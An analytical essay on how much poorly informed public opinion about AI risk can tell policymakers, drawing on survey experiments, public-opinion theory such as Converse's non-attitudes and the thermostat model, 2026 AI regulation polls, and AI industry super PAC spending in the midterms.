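Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the distraction occurs in individuals. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how significant they would be.

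In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of these harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

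This is fairly good evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least for the short-term effect of a few headlines on individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, agrees, but points out that existential risk could still crowd out other subjects in regulators' agendas or research funding. Small agencies have limited capacity to work on several subjects at once.

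Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, though existential harms are more frightening.

The experiments are less clear about how well people respond to evidence. Participants' views did shift, mainly on the risk the headlines described, as one would hope. But headlines are weak evidence, and participants had little chance to check them. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Someone who becomes more worried after reading five alarming headlines could be sensibly giving weight to a serious newspaper's concern, or could be adopting whatever view the news presents, regardless of its quality. To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary the quality of the evidence as well as its topic.

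### Knowledge and concern

If public concern came mainly from ignorance, it should fall as people learn more about AI. Studies disagree about whether it does.

Some studies find that people who know more worry less about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite 2020 research in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it, and a 2024 study in which people with more technological competence trusted it more. The experts in their own study also saw less risk than the public. But they cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Li and colleagues add that people in that study who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, so knowing about a system and using it may affect opinion differently.

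The studies measured different things, including training, general technical skill, familiarity and knowledge of one product. They also mostly compared people who already differed in other ways. People who like AI are more likely to study it or use it every day, and people who are afraid of it may avoid it. These choices alone could produce a link between familiarity and less worry, even if learning about AI changed nobody's mind. The studies therefore don't establish whether a better-informed public would be more or less worried.

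Public concern about AI is high. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

This figure does not show why people are concerned, so it is weak evidence for or against the premise. Some respondents may be judging the companies more than the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Someone who has followed how these companies behave can have good reason to distrust them and want them to slow down without being able to explain what a language model is.

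## How much poorly informed opinion can tell policymakers

The argument's second premise is that the opinions of citizens who lack grounded perceptions of AI risk give policymakers little usable information. Whether those opinions still put pressure on officials is a separate question. If the premise is right, an official who reads that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast has to ask whether the poll shows what Americans want or only how they respond to pollsters. Political scientists have debated how much such responses reveal since the 1960s, mostly using questions about subjects such as housing and foreign aid.

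### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers do not express an opinion. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

People's 1958 answers predicted their 1960 answers no better than their 1956 answers did. If people had simply changed their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that one part of the public had firm opinions that never changed, while another part answered more or less at random. Political scientists call these random answers "non-attitudes". Converse's model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, but less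 well for other questions.

Converse observed that 13 people in 20 gave the same answer when asked a typical question again. That would happen if 6 had firm opinions and the other 14 guessed, because about 7 of the guessers would repeat their earlier answer by luck. On that reading, only 30% of people had a real opinion on it. People also claim to have opinions about things that do not exist. In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about a "Metallic Metals Act" that he had invented, and 70% said they had a view on it.

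Other researchers thought Converse had gone too far. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the thesis that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people can have an attitude and still give different answers over time. LSE Blogs' *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters* attributes much of the instability to vague survey wording and the influence of the interviewer or the day's news. Someone mildly in favour of AI regulation might support it in a survey on Monday and oppose it on Tuesday, after reading about an AI system that detects cancer.

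On either account, a single answer is a poor guide to what a person thinks. Researchers can reduce measurement error by asking several questions and averaging the answers, but averaging doesn't help when the person has no opinion to measure.

### Labels for DNA

In January 2015, the economist Jayson Lusk asked 1,015 Americans whether they supported ten food policies. In *Food Demand Survey (FooDS)*, Lusk (2015) reported that 80% supported mandatory labels on foods containing DNA, almost as many as the 82% who wanted labels on genetically modified (GM) food. Nearly all food contains DNA, so shoppers would learn almost nothing from the label.

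StatsChat's *Ask a silly question, get a silly answer* (2015) offers a kinder explanation: respondents may have thought the question was about DNA that genetic engineers had added or modified, and given a sensible answer to that question instead. Lusk's *Food Demand Survey (FooDS)* for February 2015 partly tested this. It asked the question by itself, made clear that the label would indicate "the presence or absence of DNA", and found 83.5% support. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said it was false that all vegetables contain DNA, so many of them did lack the relevant knowledge.

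McFadden and Lusk (2016), in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, repeated the finding and suggested that respondents were replacing a hard question with an easier one, such as whether they would like free information about something they know little about, which few people would refuse. Respondents did not approve of everything, since only about 39% of Lusk's January sample supported a tax on sugary drinks, which has a more obvious cost. Lusk also points out in *DNA labels* that mandatory GM labels polled very well before ballot measures in four states but lost in all four.

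The 80% figure suggests that people like to know what is in their food if knowing costs them nothing, but it is almost no help in working out which label they need. Many respondents seem to have recognised the limits of their own knowledge, since 58% of McFadden and Lusk's sample wanted the Food and Drug Administration to decide on GM labels and only 8% wanted a ballot initiative.

### When errors cancel out

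Public opinion can be reliable as a whole even when individuals' opinions are not. In *The Rational Public*, the political scientists Page and Shapiro used American opinion data from the 1930s to 1990 to argue that collective opinion is coherent, reflects stable values and responds sensibly to new information. In earlier work, they examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, collective opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points.

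This is compatible with Converse's findings, because random answers tend to cancel out. Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 have firm views on an AI law, with 200 in favour and 100 against. The other 700 guess and split about evenly. The poll will show roughly 55% in favour and 45% against. An official would learn that most people with a view favour the law, but not that they outnumber opponents by two to one, or what the other 700 would want if they thought about it.

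The Condorcet jury theorem applies to questions with a right answer, such as whether a testing law would reduce AI fraud. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Take 1,001 voters who are each right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin. On average about 520.5 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of

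√(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8.

A correct majority needs 501 right answers, about 20 fewer than the voters give on average. They fall short of 501 only about 10% of the time, so the majority is right about 90% of the time, although no voter knows much.

But this result depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose that 40 of them repeat what one misleading website told them, while the other 961 judge for themselves as before. Those 961 will give about 500 right answers on average, just short of the 501 needed, and the majority's chance of being right falls from 90% to about 48%. If 100 voters follow the website, the chance falls to about 2%. If the website were instead right half the time, 100 followers would still leave the majority right only about half the time, no more often than a single voter judging alone.

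Condorcet's jury theorem also works in reverse. If about 1,000 voters are each independently right 48% of the time, the majority is right only about 10% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

People probably don't form their opinions about AI independently. Many rely on the same films, news stories and company executives, and Hoes and Gilardi found that five headlines were enough to change how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. Most people also make some of the same mistakes without being misled. If hardly any users think about how a chatbot company collects their data, a poll of a million users won't reveal the problem any more than a poll of a thousand. Shared errors are therefore a bigger worry for policymakers than random ones, because a larger sample doesn't remove them.

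### Estimating better-informed opinion

Several political scientists have tried to estimate how large the shared errors are. The usual method has four steps.

1. Survey people's opinions, their personal characteristics (such as age, sex, income and education) and how much they know about politics.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts opinion from these characteristics, and let the effect of each one depend on knowledge.
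3. Keep each person's characteristics the same, set knowledge to the highest level, and predict what that person would think.
4. Average the predictions and compare them with the opinions people actually gave.

Suppose 60% of poorly informed nurses support an AI law, but only 40% of well-informed but otherwise similar nurses do. The method predicts that support among the poorly informed nurses would fall to 40% if they knew as much as the well-informed ones.

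In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied this approach to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, and measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what the model predicted for a fully informed voter. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

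In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used factual quizzes to estimate how full information would change opinions on policy. In his estimates, support for a policy typically changed by six or seven points. Informed opinion was more liberal on some questions and more conservative on others, such as how much government should do.

The main objection to the method is that it assumes information causes the difference in opinion between well-informed and poorly informed nurses, when the two groups may also differ in ambition, trust in government or what they read. If people who already distrust regulation tend to follow politics more closely, researchers using the model will wrongly conclude that learning about politics makes people distrust regulation. Adding more characteristics to the model helps only if researchers have measured the right ones.

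Martin Gilens avoided much of this problem in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by giving facts to a random half of his respondents. For example, he told some that the crime rate had been falling and others how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts changed opinions on prison spending and foreign aid, especially among people who already knew a lot about politics. General knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the facts about a particular policy, and the first method may underestimate how much those facts matter. Random assignment shows that the facts caused the change, but the result still depends on which facts the researcher chooses.

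These studies suggest that policymakers should treat large majorities on AI differently from small ones. If better information moved seven points of support from one side to the other, it would reverse a lead of 47% to 38% but only narrow a lead of 78% to 8% to 71% to 15%. The real shift on AI could be larger than Althaus's average, because AI is a newer subject than most of those he studied.

### Questions about oversight

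Both of those margins come from a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, calls its research independent but favours stronger regulation. Daniel Colson founded the institute in 2023 to seek political action on catastrophic risks from AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight across eight framings. In five, voters chose between two approaches, and in three, they supported or opposed a single proposal. Support ranged from 59%, for government testing of AI models for national security risks, to 78%, for mandatory safety measures over no regulation. Two months before the White House agreed on a voluntary framework, voters also preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

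A sponsor that wants regulation has an incentive to ask questions that produce support for it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of its questions. In the question that produced 78%, the option for safety measures mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option for no regulation mentioned no benefits. This probably inflated the result. The three questions on single proposals also included the critics' arguments, including slower innovation and too much government power. Support for oversight on those questions was still 59% to 71%, which is a more reliable range.

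The most popular idea in the survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 86% in favour. Respondents heard no argument against it and were told of no cost, so this figure looks more like the support for DNA labels. The institute also describes partisan differences as negligible and puts the widest gap at 11 points, but its full results include a gap of 17 points. When respondents could choose only between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban.

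Support for banning new data centres in respondents' own communities depended much more on which two of the survey's three options the question offered.

| Options offered | Ban | Allow, with AI guardrails | Allow, no AI-specific rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no rules | 57% | – | 21% | 22% |
| Ban or guardrails | 38% | 47% | – | 15% |
| Guardrails or no rules | – | 73% | 6% | 20% |

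Support for the same ban fell by 19 points when the alternative changed. Voters need not have been confused, since someone who likes guardrails best and no rules least would choose the ban over no rules in the first question and guardrails over the ban in the second. The results show that the alternative offered can decide whether a ban wins or loses in a poll, and that an official who saw only the first question would misread what voters wanted.

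The size of the change is still odd. According to the Miami Herald, people commonly object to data centres because of their energy and water use, electronic waste and noise. The guardrails covered AI systems and help for displaced workers, so they would not address these objections. Some respondents may have treated the question as a vote on AI in general, or picked whatever sounded like a reasonable compromise.

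### An experiment in seven countries

Polls like this one describe whole policies, so it can be hard to tell which feature people liked. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) separated the features with a conjoint experiment, which varies several parts of a proposal at random to see which ones affect people's choices. The survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

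Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. Government authorship and international scope each added about 3 points. These figures are averages over all pairs, including the 43% or so in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, the results imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time. That preference is clear, but weaker than the AI Policy Institute's polling might suggest.

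The preference for safety was also more consistent, appearing in all three areas of use and in every country, though the result in China could have been due to chance. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured having government write the rules, those in Brazil slightly favoured technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, those in China preferred national ones, and those in the United States had no clear preference.

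Even the order of the questions affected the weaker preferences. Support for government over firms was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third subject areas people saw than in the first, a difference as large as the overall preference. Order had no clear effect on the preference for safety.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them, the results hardly changed, though the preferences became slightly stronger, as one would expect if careless answers were mostly random.

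The experiment also provides a rough test of how knowledge affects opinion. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions, including one about whether Anthropic is an AI company, preferred safety about as much as other respondents. They favoured government over firms more strongly and were somewhat more supportive of regulating AI in general. Bartels's method would attribute these differences to information, with the same risk of being wrong. The quiz also tested familiarity with AI more than understanding of its risks. Still, the results give no sign that the public's preference for safety comes from ignorance.

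People with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others did. Officials who mostly meet such people could easily underestimate how much the public cares about it.

### Direction, instrument and price

The direction of American opinion on AI regulation has been clear and steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports two nationally representative surveys, conducted in February and March and in June and July. In the second, 68% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, statistically unchanged from the first. Majorities of both parties agreed. Converse's respondents show that a stable total can hide many changes in individual answers, but random answers alone would not produce 68% for "too little" and 8% for "too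 much".

When people say there is "too little" regulation, they are judging current policy, so officials can infer from it which way to move but not how far. In a 2023 German survey reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether respondents considered existing regulation adequate. The same person could want more rules now and fewer after a strict law passed, without any change in values.

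Opinion on particular laws or bans is much less settled. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, while views of AI as a whole barely moved. Regular users of AI were less negative about its effect on the country but opposed data centres about as much as non-users did, which suggests that this opposition does not mainly reflect views of AI. A Gallup survey released in May found 70% opposed. These polls used different samples and questions, but a legislator could find a 2026 figure anywhere from 38% to 70%.

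People who agree that something should be done may also disagree about what to do. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), only 8.7% of adults chose doing nothing from a list of AI policies. Respondents could choose as many policies as they liked, but only 39.9% chose the most popular one, a tax that would fund a dividend.

We know least about how much delay or expense people would accept for safety. Several of the AI Policy Institute's questions mentioned slower innovation, but none specified how much slower, or what a review would cost. A voter who supports safety reviews might accept a month's delay to a new medical system but not a year's. Her answer would probably also depend on what she knew about the system and the review, which is why some researchers brief people before asking them.

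## When policy follows public opinion and when organised interests prevail

Americans who say the government has done too little to regulate AI are comparing the policy they want with the policy they think they have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, turned this comparison into a model of how opinion and policy affect each other.

### The thermostat model

The model starts from a simple equation:

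*R* = *W* − *P*.

*W* is the policy the public wants, *P* is the policy it has, and *R* is its "relative preference", or how much more (or less) it wants than it has. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warm enough. Similarly, the public demands more of a policy when *R* is positive, and the demand fades as the government responds.

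Suppose the public wants AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10 and the actual rules score 3, so *R* is 4. If the government closes half of the gap each year, policy rises to 5, then 6, then 6.5, and *R* falls to 0.5. A pollster would now find much less demand for more AI regulation, although people still want a strictness of 7. A legislator who concluded that the public had turned against regulation and repealed the rules would be making a mistake.

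To test whether the public behaves like this, Wlezien used surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. When defence appropriations rose by 1%, net support for more spending (the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much") fell by about 2.7 percentage points, after allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The estimate rests on only 15 years of data, but the pattern held when Wlezien left out the years with the largest increases.

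The public responded much less to social spending. A 1% rise in total spending across five social areas lowered net support by 0.18 points. For big cities, education, the environment and health, Wlezien found no clear response to spending on the area itself, probably because people heard that the president had cut social programmes but seldom heard what had happened to a particular programme's budget.

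The model does not require voters to know much. In *The Clues in the News*, Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2016) argue that people often need only a sense of whether policy has gone up or down, which news coverage can give them. They searched about 50,000 newspaper stories on defence for sentences about spending rising or falling. In 26 of the 32 years with usable data, the balance of these sentences matched the direction of spending.

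In the other half of the model, politicians respond to the signal. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* summarises earlier research in which American policy moved in the same direction as public opinion about two-thirds of the time. That is more than the half expected by chance, though other influences that happened to push policy the same way could explain some of the agreement.

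### When voters cannot see the policy

AI policy is much harder to follow than defence spending. No single figure sums it up, and a law can look strict while giving nobody the power to enforce it. In the United States, the federal government and the states both make AI rules, and Neuner and colleagues note that federalism weakens the public's response by making policymakers' actions less clear. Soroka (2017) likewise argues that the response depends on citizens having enough clear and accurate information about policy change.

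People who cannot see the actual policy will respond to the policy they believe is in place. In the table below, the public always wants a strictness of 7, and each year the government moves policy by half the gap that voters *think* exists.

| | Voters see the actual policy | Voters think policy is still at 3 | Voters think a new law raised policy to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
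| Year 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 3 |

In the second case, voters keep demanding stricter policy because they do not notice that it is getting stricter, and it ends up two points stricter than they want. In the third, a politician announces an impressive-sounding law that changes nothing, so voters stop asking for stricter policy and it stays four points laxer than they want. The government responds perfectly to public demand in all three cases.

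Ignorance of current policy is different from ignorance of AI risk. A computer scientist who understands how a model might escape human control will still send officials the wrong signal if she doesn't know what her government has done about it. A voter with a hazy idea of the risk can send a useful signal if he knows that the rules have become weaker and he wanted them stronger. *Degrees of Democracy*, a book on how opinion and policy affect each other, argues that if the public did not respond to policy, its stated preferences would be of little use even to politicians who sincerely wanted to represent it.

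The unpublished White House framework shows how the third case could arise. Americans know that the government and the leading companies have reached an agreement, but they cannot tell whether it raised the strictness of policy to 7 or left it at 3. So far, the announcement does not seem to have satisfied them. In October, two months after the agreement, 64% still thought AI was developing too fast.

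### Why companies pay closer attention

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for voters to stay ignorant about policy, because learning about it takes time and most of them have little to gain from it. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and would be $10,000 better off if the better candidate won. Finding out which candidate has the better AI policy is then worth at most a tenth of a cent to her, which is less than the time it would take is worth.

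The argument works less well for voters who care about other people. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the same one in 10 million chance is worth $3,000, which would justify a lot of reading. But an altruistic voter would also need some confidence that the reading would lead her to the better candidate, and specialists who have studied AI policy for years still disagree about it.

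Companies often have more reason to lobby than individual citizens do, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Imagine an AI rule that would cost ten companies $30 million each and benefit 300 million people by $2 each. Its total benefit would be twice its total cost. Each company would still have good reason to spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to gain $2. If the rule passed, citizens would get the $2 whether or not they had written, so each would have a reason to leave the work to others, which Olson called free riding.

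The political scientist David Truman had been more hopeful. He thought officials would avoid harming unorganised people for fear that they would organise. Olson's argument suggests that many of these people would never organise, and officials who understand this can safely ignore them.

Some of AI's harms are more concentrated. A data centre's neighbours live with its noise, know each other and know whom to blame. Olson's theory predicts that they will organise, and they have. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. By contrast, the people a faulty hiring program rejects live all over the country and mostly don't know it exists. If policy depends on who organises, it will probably deal with the data centres first, whichever problem is worse.

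Public attention to an issue also affects who wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Business leaders usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention. Lawmakers deferred to managers' expertise on a technical subject and left much of the detail to informal committees on which industry was well represented. On issues that voters cared about, business lost much of this advantage because politicians could win or lose votes over them.

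By this account, AI policy is partly quiet and partly noisy. A proposed data centre can draw enough people to fill a town hall, but very few people take an interest in the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", even though it determines which models the government checks before release.

Polls about regulation do not show how prominent AI is as a political issue, because people can support a policy without caring much about it. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 57% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, and only 9% preferred minimal regulation. Among primary voters, whom legislators have particular reason to fear, 71% wanted significant regulation. But the survey had no question about whether respondents would vote against a legislator over AI.

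### Who gets their way

Downs, Olson and Culpepper give reasons to expect ordinary citizens to lose often. In a 2014 study, Gilens and Page tried to measure how often they do, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which interest groups were for and against the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

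They then used regression to estimate the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others constant. In the results below, a coefficient of zero means that policy did not follow a group's preferences at all.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, average citizens appear to have a good deal of influence when considered alone. This influence practically disappears when the regression also includes the affluent and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when richer people want it too. Business groups had substantial influence of their own, while groups with a mass membership had little or none.

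Gilens and Page did not call America an oligarchy, though several journalists did. Other political scientists doubted their result, mainly because average and affluent Americans have such similar preferences that it is hard to tell which group influences policy.

Bashir (2015) examined how much the correlation between average and affluent citizens' preferences affects Gilens and Page's result. That correlation was 0.94 in the raw data and still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlation, in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Regression wrongly estimated that coefficient as practically zero in more than 20% of trials. The simulation weakens the original finding but does not reverse it, because a true value near zero would still produce the published result more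 often than a true value of 0.4.

Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90%. On the other 185, the two groups' levels of support differed by only about 11 percentage points on average. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

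This is reassuring, but a group can win without having influence. The government made only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes, about a third, so a group that opposed every proposal would have "won" about two-thirds of the time even if every politician had ignored it. Bashir notes that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens tended to support the status quo more often, so some of their wins may have come from Congress doing nothing.

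Rich Americans also often fail to change policy. When at least 80% of affluent Americans favoured a change, the government made it 52% of the time, compared with 47% for average citizens. Much of the gap between American policy and public opinion may therefore come from how hard it is to pass anything, whoever wants it.

So we should not believe that average Americans have no influence, or that they have as much as the rich. For AI, the result on interest groups probably matters more than the one on income, since the dispute is mainly about what companies may do. The interest-group result also depends less on separating the preferences of middle-income people from those of the rich. But the preferences of average Americans, the rich and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes. Gilens and Page also did not account for what people knew. Affluent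 people tend to follow politics more closely, so some of the apparent influence of income could come from attention to politics.

### AI money

By 2024, many specialists thought that AI companies had too much influence on policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about industry's influence on academic research. Because the interviews collected experts' views of how influence worked, they do not measure how much influence companies had.

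The sums have since grown much larger. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. AI companies, executives and investors then gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on money in politics. Some of this money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

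*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, mostly through two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans.

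Sataua's figures for some of the main contests show that neither side could rely on winning.

| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC in favour of data centres, $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
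| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz; Public First, $0.86m for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $0.59m for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $0.27m for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Most of the money went into the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on the race involving Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier models. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats.

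Donating to a candidate who is certain to win can earn a legislator's goodwill, and it improves the donor's record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI networks, advertised a success rate of roughly 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Another of White's articles, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the two industries in the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the combined spending, so these losses are weaker evidence about AI.

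Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results support this up to a point. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Election results might not show the main effect of this spending, though. A legislator in another state who watched a super PAC spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide to write a bill about something other than AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules as one aim of the spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides have since moved into state elections too. White thinks much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress comes from fear of their dominance. If so,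 a few expensive defeats should reduce that power.

The spending also complicates the claim that organised interests pull AI policy away from what the public wants. In the most expensive contest, the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. But the public was not necessarily well represented. Public First's largest known supporter is an AI company, and strict rules can benefit a company that can meet them more easily than its rivals. Competition between two sets of donors also does little to address problems that interest neither of them, and no super PAC represents job applicants with complaints about hiring programs.

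### Capture or persuasion

People often infer regulatory capture from the policy itself. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, an opinion piece from March 2026, alleges "blatant industry capture" in President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. It cites a poll in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. The order seems to diverge from those voters' stated preferences in the direction industry favoured. But a president who sincerely believed that 50 sets of rules would slow American AI could have signed the same order without any lobbying.

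The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a stricter test for capture. A critic should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately brought this about. The first requirement is hard to meet for AI, because people disagree about which standard of the public interest to use and about how large the risks are.

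A policy that moves towards industry's position after heavy lobbying may still result from honest persuasion. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does. If a company's engineer shows officials that a proposed safety test can't detect the danger it is meant to detect, the officials should drop the test, even if the company benefits.

To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether independent specialists accept the company's argument after examining it, and whether the company says the same thing in private. A firm would be hard to defend if it told Congress that a rule would ruin it but told investors that the cost was trivial. Researchers could also compare officials who heard similar arguments but received different amounts of money, or send legislators the same evidence, under a company's name for some and a university's for others. If officials found the argument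 convincing only when it came with a donation or the prospect of a job, that would look much more like capture.

The timing of donations is weaker evidence. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's spending on President Trump's incoming administration clearly gained it influence over policy. This may be true, but the administration might have favoured light regulation anyway. A donation could also be protection money rather than a bribe. The economist Fred McChesney has argued that some donations are closer to extortion, in which politicians threaten an industry with harmful rules and collect money for not imposing them.

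Capture does not require anyone to be dishonest. Most of the channels that Wei's experts described involve no improper payment. An official who spends years talking almost entirely to AI developers may sincerely come to share their view of which risks matter. Even if every conversation is honest, policy could still end up where the industry wanted it because officials heard from nobody with a different view.

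### Following people who know more

Voters can influence AI policy without studying it by judging politicians on results, as they do when they vote out a government after a recession. The political scientist V. O. Key thought that politicians try to anticipate such judgments, which gives them a reason to prevent an AI disaster that voters are not yet thinking about. The incentive is weaker if the disaster is likely to happen after the politician retires.

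Voters can also take cues from people who know more. In 1988, Californians had to choose among five competing ballot measures on insurance, which few had time to master. In Arthur Lupia's exit poll, reported in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like those who knew a lot.

Something similar may have happened in South Carolina in 2026. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the $4.8 million against her. A voter who had never read an AI bill could learn from this who wanted Graham to win, and might reasonably draw a conclusion. We do not know how many votes this changed. But spending that voters notice can warn them about the candidate it supports, which may be one reason super PACs have names that don't mention AI, like Jobs and Democracy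 or American Mission.

Cues can mislead as well. In the experiments in Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged a welfare proposal largely by which party supported it, and much less by whether it was generous or harsh. A voter who follows a party on AI will be well served only if the party has thought about AI and shares her values.

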